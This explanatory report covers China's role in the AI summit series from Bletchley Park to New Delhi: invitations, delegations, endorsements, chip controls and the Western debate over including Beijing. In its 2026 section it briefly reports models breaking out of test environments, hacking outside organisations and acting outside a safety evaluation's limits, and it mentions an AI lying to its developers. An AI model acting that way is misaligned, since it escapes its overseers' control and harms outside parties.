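# China's participation in the AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

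## The summit series and how a government takes part in it

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence that began in Britain in November 2023. Ministers and heads of government attend, along with company executives and researchers, and each summit so far has produced at least one written declaration that lists the governments endorsing it. China has endorsed the declarations of Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi, but not the one that ministers agreed at Seoul.

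The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It dealt with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time, and the harm they might do. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, which added innovation and inclusion to the agenda alongside safety. France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The agenda now covered five topics: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. India's AI Impact Summit opened in New Delhi on 16 February 2026 under the headings People, Planet and Progress. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*). The United Arab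 Emirates will host the following one in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026).

### What the host decides

No treaty created the series and no permanent office runs it. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo written shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) describe an improvised arrangement in which the host draws up the guest list and sets the agenda, so each summit's focus has largely followed the host country's priorities. They called for agreed membership criteria, a small standing staff, and hosts chosen two years ahead. The United Arab Emirates has been named host for 2028, which partly meets the last proposal, but the host still decides whom to invite.

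China has a seat and a vote in the United Nations General Assembly by right, whoever is in the chair, but it attends an AI summit as a guest and depends on a different host government each time to invite it. The obvious remedy is a permanent secretariat, but Velasco and colleagues point out that housing one in an existing international organisation could damage trust. They give the example of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies to which China does not belong.

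The host also decides who meets whom. At Bletchley Park, the British government held the first day for ministers from all the invited countries and the second for a smaller group of leaders. Seoul kept this division, and the same smaller group met by video. China was included in the ministers' meetings but not the leaders' meetings. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the members of the smaller group as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the European Union.

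Leaders and ministers agreed separate texts. Of the three Seoul documents, leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration and its annex on 21 May, and ministers agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement a day later, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. China was not invited to the leaders' session, so its absence from the leaders' documents doesn't show what it thought of them. Its absence from the ministers' statement may reflect its opinion, since Chinese officials were there.

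### How a text comes about

The host drafts the summit statement, circulates it, takes comments and settles a final version, usually before delegates travel. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records in unusual detail how one participant took part in this process before the Paris summit. The European Commission announced in November 2024 that it intended to endorse any statements the summit produced, and in early December it obtained a mandate to negotiate them. It took successive drafts to the member states on 14, 21 and 31 January, collected their written comments, and presented the final version on 4 February.

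With negotiations over, the Council of the European Union asked the member governments for a yes-or-no vote in its *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). All of them had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025). A copy of the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, still has "XX countries" in its first line because nobody yet knew how many governments would join the statement.

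The process in New Delhi was much the same. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) dates from 10 February, nine days before the declaration itself, and has the letters A, B and C in place of the endorsing countries' names. Apart from corrections to spelling and grammar, the text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) later published matches the draft almost word for word, so only the list of endorsing countries remained open in those nine days.

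Beijing publishes no comparable record of how it clears summit texts internally, but the same timetable presumably applies to it. A government that objects to a sentence in the declaration has to get it changed in the weeks before the summit. After that, it can only accept the sentence or decline to endorse the declaration.

### What endorsement means

"Endorsed" describes a government's support for a summit declaration more accurately than the commonly used "signed". The government only agrees to be named under the text. No parliament ratifies it, no court can apply it, and a government that later ignores it faces no penalty. The EU classes such texts as "non-binding instruments". A footnote to the Paris text limits it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", so the summit series does not cover military AI.

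The wording of a non-binding text can still imply more or less commitment. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants "resolve to support" an international network of research on frontier AI safety, which is at least a promise of effort, though they also recognise that national approaches may differ. In the New Delhi Declaration, they mostly "take note of" things, such as a charter on spreading access to AI that the declaration describes as voluntary. A country can take note of a charter, acknowledging that it exists, without joining it. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

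Endorsements of summit statements are worth studying, even though the statements are unenforceable, because governments take them seriously. The EU spent more than two months authorising, commenting on and approving one short statement. The United States and Britain went to Paris and declined to endorse a text that could not have bound them to anything. The value of an endorsement is presumably political, since others can quote it back at the government that gave it, and it lends weight to the host and the host's choice of subject. It is thin evidence of what a government will go on to do, but better evidence of which language that government is willing to be associated with.

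A government's absence from a list is harder to interpret. It may object to the wording, or may not have cleared it at home in time. Brazil is listed under the Bletchley Declaration but not under the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which is a reason to look for further evidence before treating any absence as a refusal. Countries can also join after a summit ends. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that three more countries had joined within days of the New Delhi summit, and the official list now has 92 entries.

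Eligibility to endorse the summit declarations has also loosened a little. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that companies, academics and civil society attend the summits but only governments subscribe to the final declarations. This describes well where the power lies, but it is not quite accurate, because the EU has been on the lists of endorsers from the start and the New Delhi list includes the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

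### China's record

Being invited, attending, speaking and endorsing are four separate events, though press reports often treat them as one. The Bletchley Declaration encouraged this by listing its endorsers under the heading "countries represented". Every country represented at Bletchley did endorse the declaration, but China attended the Seoul summit without endorsing, and the American vice president spoke at Paris although his government did not endorse.

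| Summit | Invited | Attended, and who led | Spoke | Endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | To the ministers' day; not in the leaders' group | Yes: Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology | Yes, at the opening session | Yes, the Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul, 2024 | To the ministers' session; not in the leaders' group | Yes, in person; the British co-host's announcement names no head of delegation | Joined the ministers' discussions | No |
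| Paris, 2025 | Yes | Yes: Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | Yes | Yes, the Paris Statement |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Yes | The declaration counts China among "participants" but names no delegates | The declaration lists no speakers | Yes, the New Delhi Declaration |

The source for the Seoul row is the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which reports that China sent people from government, academia, civil society and leading companies and "engaged in" the talks on AI safety. For Paris, RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported both Zhang's speech and China's endorsement. The New Delhi Declaration is firm evidence of endorsement but of little else. It refers to participants who "gathered in New Delhi", but governments could join afterwards, so a listed government may not have attended.

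Wu, a vice-minister, was a deputy within one ministry, whereas Zhang, a vice premier, ranked above every minister. Protocol explains some of the difference. Britain invited China to a day for ministers, for which a vice-minister is a fairly ordinary choice. France devoted one of its two days to heads of state and government and opened the summit to far more countries, so a vice-minister would have looked like a snub. Rank is some evidence of how much Beijing cared, but only after allowing for what the host had asked for.

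### Who acts for China

Zhang is a vice premier in the State Council, China's cabinet, which Premier Li Qiang heads. The State Council oversees the ministries and issues the national plans for AI, beginning with the development plan of 2017. When a vice premier travels, he speaks for the whole government and can announce things that no single ministry could.

Wu came from the Ministry of Science and Technology, which plans and funds research. It is the natural counterpart of the British science and technology department that organised Bletchley, and it tends to take the lead when organisers present a meeting as scientific. The Foreign Ministry handles diplomacy. Its officials negotiate AI resolutions at the United Nations, and they led the Chinese side in government talks on AI with the United States in Geneva in May 2024. The ministry also presents China's general positions abroad, including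 the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that Xi Jinping announced two weeks before Bletchley.

The Cyberspace Administration of China is less visible at summits but important at home. It is both a government regulator and a Communist Party office, with authority over online content and data and, since August 2023, over the generative AI services that companies offer to the Chinese public. If China agreed abroad to a particular way of testing or restricting AI models, the Cyberspace Administration would be one of the bodies responsible for making Chinese companies comply. The choice of delegation gives only a rough clue to whether Beijing has classed a meeting as science, diplomacy or high politics, because the agencies' responsibilities overlap and they consult one another privately.

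### Chips, and a word with two meanings

The United States and China have been in dispute over chips during every summit, although the subject is not on the agenda. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Developers need thousands of these chips to train and run large models, and American firms, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the best ones. The United States tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, to cover chips that Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market, and tightened them again in December 2024, two months before Paris. It has also loosened some restrictions. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. American officials defend the controls on national security grounds. The Chinese government regards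 them as an attempt to hold the country back, and in its Global AI Governance Initiative, published a day after the October 2023 tightening, it opposed barriers and coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. Chinese officials who call for equal access to AI at the summits are usually asking for access to chips as well.

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety", roughly protection from accidents and unintended harm, and "security", roughly protection from enemies and attackers. Listeners can tell which is meant only from the neighbouring word, as in *shipin anquan* (food safety) and *guojia anquan* (national security). The phrase *rengong zhineng anquan*, "AI *anquan*", is ambiguous. It can refer to a model that escapes human control, stolen data, a cyberattack, or content that the authorities regard as a threat to political stability.

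Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so translators into English have to choose between them. RTHK's English report has Zhang offering in Paris to work with other countries to "safeguard security"; "safeguard safety" would be just as faithful to the Chinese, though clumsy in English. Translating into Chinese is also difficult, because "safe" and "secure" in the Paris Statement's phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" would both become *anquan*. In the Chinese title of a 2024 General Assembly resolution that uses the same phrase, the UN's translators avoided the repetition by rendering "secure" as *kekao*, "reliable". When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, to mark a turn towards crime and national security, the most straightforward Chinese translation of the name did not change.

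## The Western argument over inviting China

As the first host, Britain had no precedent for deciding whether to invite China, and politicians and researchers argued about it in public through the summer and autumn of 2023. Most of the reasons people in the West now give for or against dealing with Beijing on AI came up then.

### How Britain decided

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit in June 2023. The legal scholar Bradford (2023) thought the biggest decision facing British officials was whether to invite China or hold a more exclusive gathering for the G7 and other countries that want to protect liberal democracy. By mid-September Downing Street had invited Beijing, but news had just broken that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. Stacey and Milmo (2023), in *Sunak may ban China from half of AI summit amid spying concerns*,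 reported that the government might admit Chinese officials on the first day only, partly because of worries about espionage. The arrest was not the direct cause.

An MP asked the government that month how the invitation to China might affect national security. The science and technology department replied in writing on 17 October that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations (UK Parliament, *China*, 2023).

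Sunak (2023) made the case for inviting China in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society in London on 26 October. He accepted that some people wanted China excluded, but replied that no strategy for AI could be serious "without at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". He did not promise that China would cooperate, and he admitted the same day that he could not be certain its officials would attend. He said governments had no shared understanding of the risks, so he wanted the summit to agree a first international statement describing them. He also wanted an expert panel, inspired by the UN's climate science panel, with members nominated by the countries and organisations attending. Without China, both the statement and the panel would have represented only some of the countries building advanced AI.

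Liz Truss, who had been prime minister for 49 days the year before, wrote to Sunak asking him to reconsider, and her letter came out just after he had spoken. City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* quoted it at length. Truss objected that the Chinese state had used technology to help oppress millions of people, and that it regarded AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She also said that no reasonable person would expect China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit, given its attitude to international law. In 2020 the government had decided to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks, and she argued that the same reasoning should have ruled out inviting China.

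Conservative critics of Beijing were divided over Liz Truss's objection to the invitation. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, called the invitation "astonishing" and said that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". Bob Seely, who had also pressed for a tougher China policy, said it was broadly good news (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*). He expected China to look at what others were doing and then go its own way, but he did not want to shut it out of the conversation before it had begun.

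There is less evidence about Britain's allies. Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, a short news summary that cites nobody, lists Japan, the United States and the European Union as resisting the idea. That is plausible, at least for the United States. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) mentions a general expectation that Britain would stay closely aligned with American policy on China, and the United States had tightened its chip controls that same month. But any objections did not stop these allies from attending. Several G7 leaders missed the summit, though Chatham House did not connect their absence with the Chinese invitation.

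According to Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Sunak's advisers knew that the party's hawks opposed inviting China, but felt that any agreement without China's support would mean far less. The political damage turned out to be small. A week later, Gill judged in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that Sunak had survived the controversy.

### Rules with a gap in them

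The main argument for inviting China, the one in the written answer and in Sunak's speech, goes roughly like this:

1. Chinese companies can build frontier AI, or soon will.
2. The worst harms from frontier AI, such as help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, would not stop at borders.
3. China is more likely to follow rules that it helped to write.

If all three are true, rules written without China leave everyone exposed to whatever Chinese developers do, and inviting China is an easy way to reduce that risk.

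In 2023 the first premise was partly a forecast. Jeffrey Ding, who studies China's technology at George Washington University, said in Henshall's *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023) that ChatGPT sometimes beat Baidu's Ernie Bot, its nearest Chinese equivalent, even in Chinese. He still counted China as one of the two major players and thought the gap might soon close. Garfinkel and Heim wrote in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, a summary of an expert workshop held before the summit, that chip controls would probably only delay China's ability to build high-risk models.

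Few people disputed the second premise. Carnegie Endowment (2024) later summarized the common interest by saying that nobody wants a powerful AI system that lies to its own developers, especially one built into weapons or critical infrastructure.

The disagreement is over the third premise. Garfinkel and Heim gave two reasons for it. A government is more likely to adopt a framework that it can honestly say it helped create, and Chinese AI policy in 2023 could still be shaped. They called this "plasticity" and expected it to fade as China wrote its own regulations and took its own public positions. The OECD and the G7 would leave China out by default, and the United Nations might struggle to make progress, so several people at the workshop thought the British summit might be the only chance.

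Beijing may have been less open to influence than this suggests. It had published rules for generative AI in July, ahead of the EU, Britain and the United States, and had already announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative.

Truss rejected the third premise outright, since a government that ignores its agreements will ignore this one too, whoever wrote it. Horsfall, who supported the invitation, granted in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* that her point "may well be true" but still thought Britain was right to try to build consensus. These views are compatible because the summit asked for so little. A government cannot break a statement that AI carries certain risks the way it can break a treaty, so China's record on treaties matters less than Truss supposed. But if the text asks too little of China for a breach to matter, China's endorsement does little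 to restrain it. The endorsement is valuable because it helps establish a common description of the problem, which later and stricter agreements would need.

Chatham House also argued that a Chinese delegation would help the British government in its aim to lead on AI governance, because it would give the summit more weight with several G7 leaders absent.

### Agreements between rivals

The argument so far assumes that China and the West can agree on something worthwhile. Robert Trager, an Oxford specialist in AI governance, defended that assumption to Henshall by citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads pointed at each other, yet they still agreed on a treaty to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Trager's point is that rivals can reach an agreement without good relations in general, as long as they share an interest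 in one outcome.

The precedent supports the general point better than it supports any particular deal on AI. The treaty let five countries keep their weapons, while its other members promised never to acquire any and accepted inspections, so the two superpowers were mostly agreeing to restrain other countries. In a comparable bargain on AI, Washington and Beijing would work together to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists or small states, which is easier to imagine than either of them holding back its own companies. An AI deal would also be harder to verify, because inspectors can count fuel rods and weigh uranium, but anyone can copy a trained model onto a set of hard drives. China denounced the treaty as discriminatory for years and joined only in 1992, which gives some support to those who want China present at the drafting stage.

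Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubted that China would keep shared problems separate from the rivalry. He told Henshall that American diplomats had tried to keep climate change, space debris and biological risks separate, and had been frustrated because, in their view, China "chronically subordinates" such issues to its manoeuvring against the United States. In August 2022, for example, Beijing suspended climate talks with Washington because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. If China treated AI safety the same way, the West would have given it leverage, since Beijing could threaten to walk out whenever it wanted something else.

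Drexel presented this only as the American perception, and it fairly describes one half of the relationship. But the climate talks resumed within months, and Washington mixes issues too. Drexel himself said that the United States had "declared something close to economic war" on China over chips. His objection is strongest against talks between two governments, which either can end by leaving. At a summit with more than two dozen governments, China would be walking out on countries whose good opinion it wants.

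He also suspected that joining safety discussions might simply buy Beijing time to catch up. But if China's leaders came to believe that the chip controls had made catching up impossible, he thought they might push for strict international safety rules to slow the Americans down.

### Repression, legitimacy and leaks

Truss objected first to China's presence itself, whatever the summit might achieve. The Chinese government uses AI to watch and control its own people. Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher, told Henshall that its cutting-edge work in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, had gone into domestic surveillance, perhaps at odds with values it had endorsed in international agreements. On this argument, inviting such a government means accepting it as a fit partner for deciding how the world should use AI. Seely favoured the invitation but was aware of this concern.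 He foresaw an open-society approach to AI and a closed-society one competing for countries in between, such as India and those of the Middle East and South America. A government trying to win those countries over would benefit from having helped write the common principles.

A two-day conference may not confer much legitimacy, and China already has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. If Chatham House was right that a Chinese delegation would help Britain, it is also hard to tell which country was lending standing to the other. The better reply is that Britain invited China to discuss frontier AI, where their interests overlap, and was not passing judgement on the rest of Chinese policy. But Garfinkel and Heim warned that people would explore some topics less freely with Chinese officials in the room, and state surveillance is probably one of them. A summit narrow enough for China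 to attend comfortably is a poor place to object to what China does with AI.

The Huawei comparison is weaker, because a vice-minister attending a conference gains nothing comparable to the power a company may gain over a phone network by supplying some of its equipment. The invitation was also compatible with the government's published foreign policy. As Chatham House noted, the 2023 update of that policy called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge" but left room for constructive relations, depending on the choices China made.

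Seely's remark that China would "see what everyone is up to" suggests a different worry, that Western countries would give away knowledge. Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, responded to that worry in the week of the summit, saying in City AM's *UK minister* that the meeting was about safety and "absolutely not" about innovations in AI, which Britain would not want to share with anyone but its allies.

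Researchers cannot always separate the two cleanly. To find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, testers have to work out how to draw out that ability, and their method is useful to anyone who wants it. Training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. But ministers reading prepared statements to one another exchange very little of this knowledge, so the worry is a better reason for caution about joint testing or shared research than for keeping China out of a summit. Information also travels in both directions. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

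Garfinkel and Heim also recorded an objection unrelated to Chinese conduct. One person at their workshop opposed the invitation because it could make the summit less productive by reducing other governments' enthusiasm and giving delegates more to disagree about.

### A seat for some of it

Many of these objections apply to some conversations and not others, which is why Britain ended up looking for something between a full seat and none. Garfinkel and Heim thought that side meetings of smaller groups would take care of part of the problem. The government's own solution was to divide the summit by day. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, explained in a remark quoted by MR Online that in some sessions "like-minded countries" would be working together, so it might not be appropriate for China to join. (Chinese officials did attend one ministers' meeting on the second day, as The Japan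 Times (2023) reported.)

This arrangement protects candid talk among allies, and it probably made the invitation easier to defend at home. But it weakens the best argument for inviting China, because a government that leaves before the inner group meets has little reason to think of itself as a co-creator of the result.

Velasco and colleagues proposed a different division in their memo on the future of the series. They would split each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, and its members would be a fixed group of countries, with the leading AI companies perhaps attending as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more governments and would take up the benefits of AI and its wider effects on society. The memo suggests four possible criteria for Track 1:

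- national capability in AI
- jurisdiction over the companies that build the most advanced systems
- a concentration of expert talent
- a regulatory framework, either in place or in preparation

The memo's tentative list of sixteen members adds China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates to the eleven members of the leaders' group that met at Seoul. It would keep an inner group but choose members for their importance in AI rather than for being like-minded. China, which the British arrangement had placed in the outer group because of its politics, would join the inner group because of its companies.

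Track 1 members would set the agenda on advanced AI, and political declarations would focus on their track. They would also choose future hosts, and only they could bid, so China could one day host the summit. The memo separately advises choosing neutral venues so that all the major AI powers will attend.

Several of its co-authors work at Chinese institutions, including Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Their co-authorship suggests that some well-placed Chinese scholars find the design acceptable, but not that Beijing would accept it. The scholars may not support every part of it either, since according to the memo, authorship does not imply agreement with each recommendation.

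The memo concedes that a fixed membership could look elitist and that fair criteria would be hard to agree on. Its sample list illustrates the second problem, since several countries on it have no company near the AI frontier, and a government left off could reasonably object to Spain's inclusion. The plan would not satisfy Truss either, because she objected to the Chinese state's conduct and the plan would promote China to the inner group. No host has yet taken up the idea.

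### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Every later host has invited China, which has settled the British dispute within the summit series. The argument has continued elsewhere, but two of the facts people were arguing about have changed.

By September 2026, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Chinese models had made major advances and gained customers among American companies, even though China still could not buy the best chips. Supporters of inviting China no longer have to predict that its AI will become important. Rules that ignored Chinese developers would now miss models that American businesses already use. The risks have also become more concrete. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists incidents from the summer of 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke out of test environments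 or hacked outside organisations. It also lists a case in which a model from the Chinese company Moonshot acted outside the intended limits of a safety evaluation.

Progress may have made China less willing to accept limits, however, as Drexel's reasoning in 2023 would predict. When several American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the talk as fearmongering. President Trump rejected the idea as well. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", he wrote before meeting Xi Jinping in Washington that month, and added that this was China's position too, a remark quoted by SCSP (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

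The American position has also changed. Everyone in the British dispute assumed that the United States and its allies would write the common rules, and disagreed about whether China should help. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), who led the American delegation, recalled that Vice President Vance had set out in Paris to move the conversation from safety to opportunity. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Kratsios then told the delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Inviting China cannot close the gap in a set of common rules if the country with most of the leading developers does not want such rules.

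American policy is less absolute than that sentence. The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and Brookings pointed out that Kratsios described regulatory and other frameworks as necessary while the administration worked with Congress on a national framework. Washington and Beijing can evidently still both accept a declaration that requires little.

The argument over excluding China has moved from who attends the summits to who can use the technology. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the G7 discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models, while China's top diplomat called for a global organisation for AI cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their models in China, and both have called for cooperation with China on safety.

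According to ABC News, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a September 2026 essay that any worldwide slowing of AI "will require cooperation with China", but also that the United States should hold back China's progress, in part by keeping the chip controls. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

The two halves of his position are compatible in principle. The United States and its allies embargoed sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc throughout the negotiation of the non-proliferation treaty. But the Soviet Union did not have to accept second place under that treaty, and China would have to accept something close to it under a slowdown combined with chip controls. Lim (2026) argued in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal say when countries set AI standards. If so, the British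 compromise of 2023, which gave China a place on only one of the summit's two days, would be harder to offer now.

Those who still favour engagement tend to ask for less than Sunak's critics feared he sought. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News that a formal agreement between Trump and Xi might be nearly impossible but was unnecessary, because it would be enough for both men to acknowledge that AI is a risk to both countries. At their meeting, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither agreed to slow down.

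## China at Bletchley Park in 2023

Six days before the summit opened, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, confirmed that China had accepted Britain's invitation, as LBC reported in *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). He added that ministers would wait and see whether Chinese officials came. The American ambassador in London, Jane Hartley, distanced the United States from the invitation. "This is the UK invitation, this is not the US," she told Reuters in a story that NDTV carried.

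### The offer and the delegation

Britain gave China a prominent place on the first day. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, opened the first session. Comments from "nations at the frontier of AI development" followed, and China was one of the countries that spoke. Delegates then split up for eight roundtables, four on the risks of frontier AI and four on what companies, governments and scientists should do about them. On the second day, Sunak was to meet a small group of governments, companies and experts while Donelan met her "international counterparts" to agree next steps.

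China sent Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology, a computer scientist and former president of Zhejiang University. That summer he had suggested at a conference in Beijing that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution", according to the summary in *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*, from a library of translated Chinese documents run by CSIS, an American think tank.

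The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes four Chinese organisations besides the Chinese government: Alibaba, Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety. They are among 40 entries for industry and 46 for academia and civil society. Baidu, the maker of Ernie Bot, is not on the list. All four listed organisations attended, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #4*. Concordia AI later recalled that its chief executive, Brian Tse, shared a study of AI safety work in China with other attendees at the summit.

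Some Chinese scientists had already gone much further in public than their government would. In October, Andrew Yao, one of China's most prominent computer scientists, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University joined Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in convening Chinese and Western researchers at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) announced the result on the eve of the summit. The signatories warned that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades, according to the text reproduced in a LessWrong post, *The actual statement*. They wanted governments to register models above a certain capability and set red lines that would trigger an immediate shutdown, and developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety. The post also quotes a news report that several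 signatories were Chinese academics who would be at Bletchley.

Yao also co-wrote a paper, dated 26 October, calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Bill Drexel, the Washington analyst who doubted that China would cooperate, told Henshall that the Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions, so he would not be surprised if the scholars had cleared their plans with officials first. He had no direct evidence for this. Alternatively, the scholars may have judged the subject safe because Xi Jinping had announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative a week earlier.

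### Wu's speech

Wu spoke at the opening session, sharing the stage with Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary. Raimondo's department had just extended the chip controls to the A800 and H800, Nvidia chips that many Chinese developers relied on, according to NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI amid tech clash* (2023). China's foreign ministry had responded by accusing the United States of violating the principles of competition and a market economy. At the summit, Raimondo talked about American leadership and announced an American AI safety institute that would work with the British one. Donelan called the Chinese officials' attendance a "massive" gesture.

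In the passages that news agencies quoted, Wu mentioned neither chips nor the United States. He came closest when he said, in the official translation, that countries "regardless of their size and scale have equal rights to develop and use AI". Drexel took this as an allusion to the chip controls, and with Raimondo standing nearby it is hard to read it otherwise. Few governments deny that other countries may use AI, but a country that cannot buy the hardware can do little with a right to develop it. The sentence also works as a promise to small and poor countries, which have no dispute with the United States over chips, and Wu probably welcomed the ambiguity.

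He also promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, according to *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. The initiative opposes barriers that disrupt the AI supply chain, so promoting it was a second, less direct reference to the controls.

Horsfall quotes Wu as calling for cooperation to make AI technologies "available to the public on open source terms". A developer that releases a model openly publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download and adapt them. Drexel pointed out that China benefits from open release, and that some people in the West were moving away from it for fear that criminals or terrorists would misuse the strongest models. He did not link this point to the chip controls, but adapting an existing model takes far fewer chips than training one, so open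 models are worth more to a country that is short of chips.

Wu's point about openness touched on a dispute recorded in the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Some participants thought open models particularly risky, while others thought they promoted innovation and transparency, including in safety research. Openness is also in some tension with Wu's call to keep AI under human control, which was the part of his speech closest to the British agenda and gave RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) its headline. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them if the model turns out to be dangerous.

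Wu wanted developing countries to have more representation and more say in AI governance. His audience included delegations from Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. His request was also a mild criticism of the summit, since Britain had chosen the guests and left out most of the world's governments. He offered to help build an international mechanism, but translations differ on how widely countries would participate in it. The summit's interpreters said "broadening participation", while Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) has "universal participation", which would mean something closer to the United Nations than to the fairly broad participation at Bletchley.

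Xinhua, the state news agency, also attributed several positions to the delegation as a whole, including that countries should attach "equal importance to development and security". The phrase comes almost unchanged from the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), in an English text from the Chinese Consulate General in Sydney. The Chinese word for "security" here, *anquan*, also means "safety", so at a meeting called the AI Safety Summit the delegation was in effect arguing that safety should not take priority over development.

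The delegation's efforts had a small effect on the British hosts' summary, which mentioned China's initiative, alongside Korean and African ones, as an example of work going on elsewhere.

### What the Bletchley Declaration commits its endorsers to

Governments had agreed the text of the Bletchley Declaration before the summit opened, so little that Wu said there could have changed it. Its most substantial part describes the risks of AI. In the version that the UK government published, the endorsers accept that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They name cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and add that frontier AI may amplify disinformation. They also accept that some of the danger comes from models not doing what people intend, which is hard to predict because nobody fully understands what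 the models can do. China had not endorsed such a statement alongside the United States before. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called the declaration the first international statement about the nature of all those risks. He also said that the people who had told him not to invite China were wrong, as were those who had told him he would never get an agreement with it.

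The declaration contains much less on action. Its endorsers set an agenda of identifying "AI safety risks of shared concern" and building a scientific understanding of them together, and of building "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each country writes its own. They would collaborate "as appropriate", and they recognised that approaches may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". A government could meet all of this by continuing what it was already doing, and nothing in the declaration required China to change its rules for generative AI.

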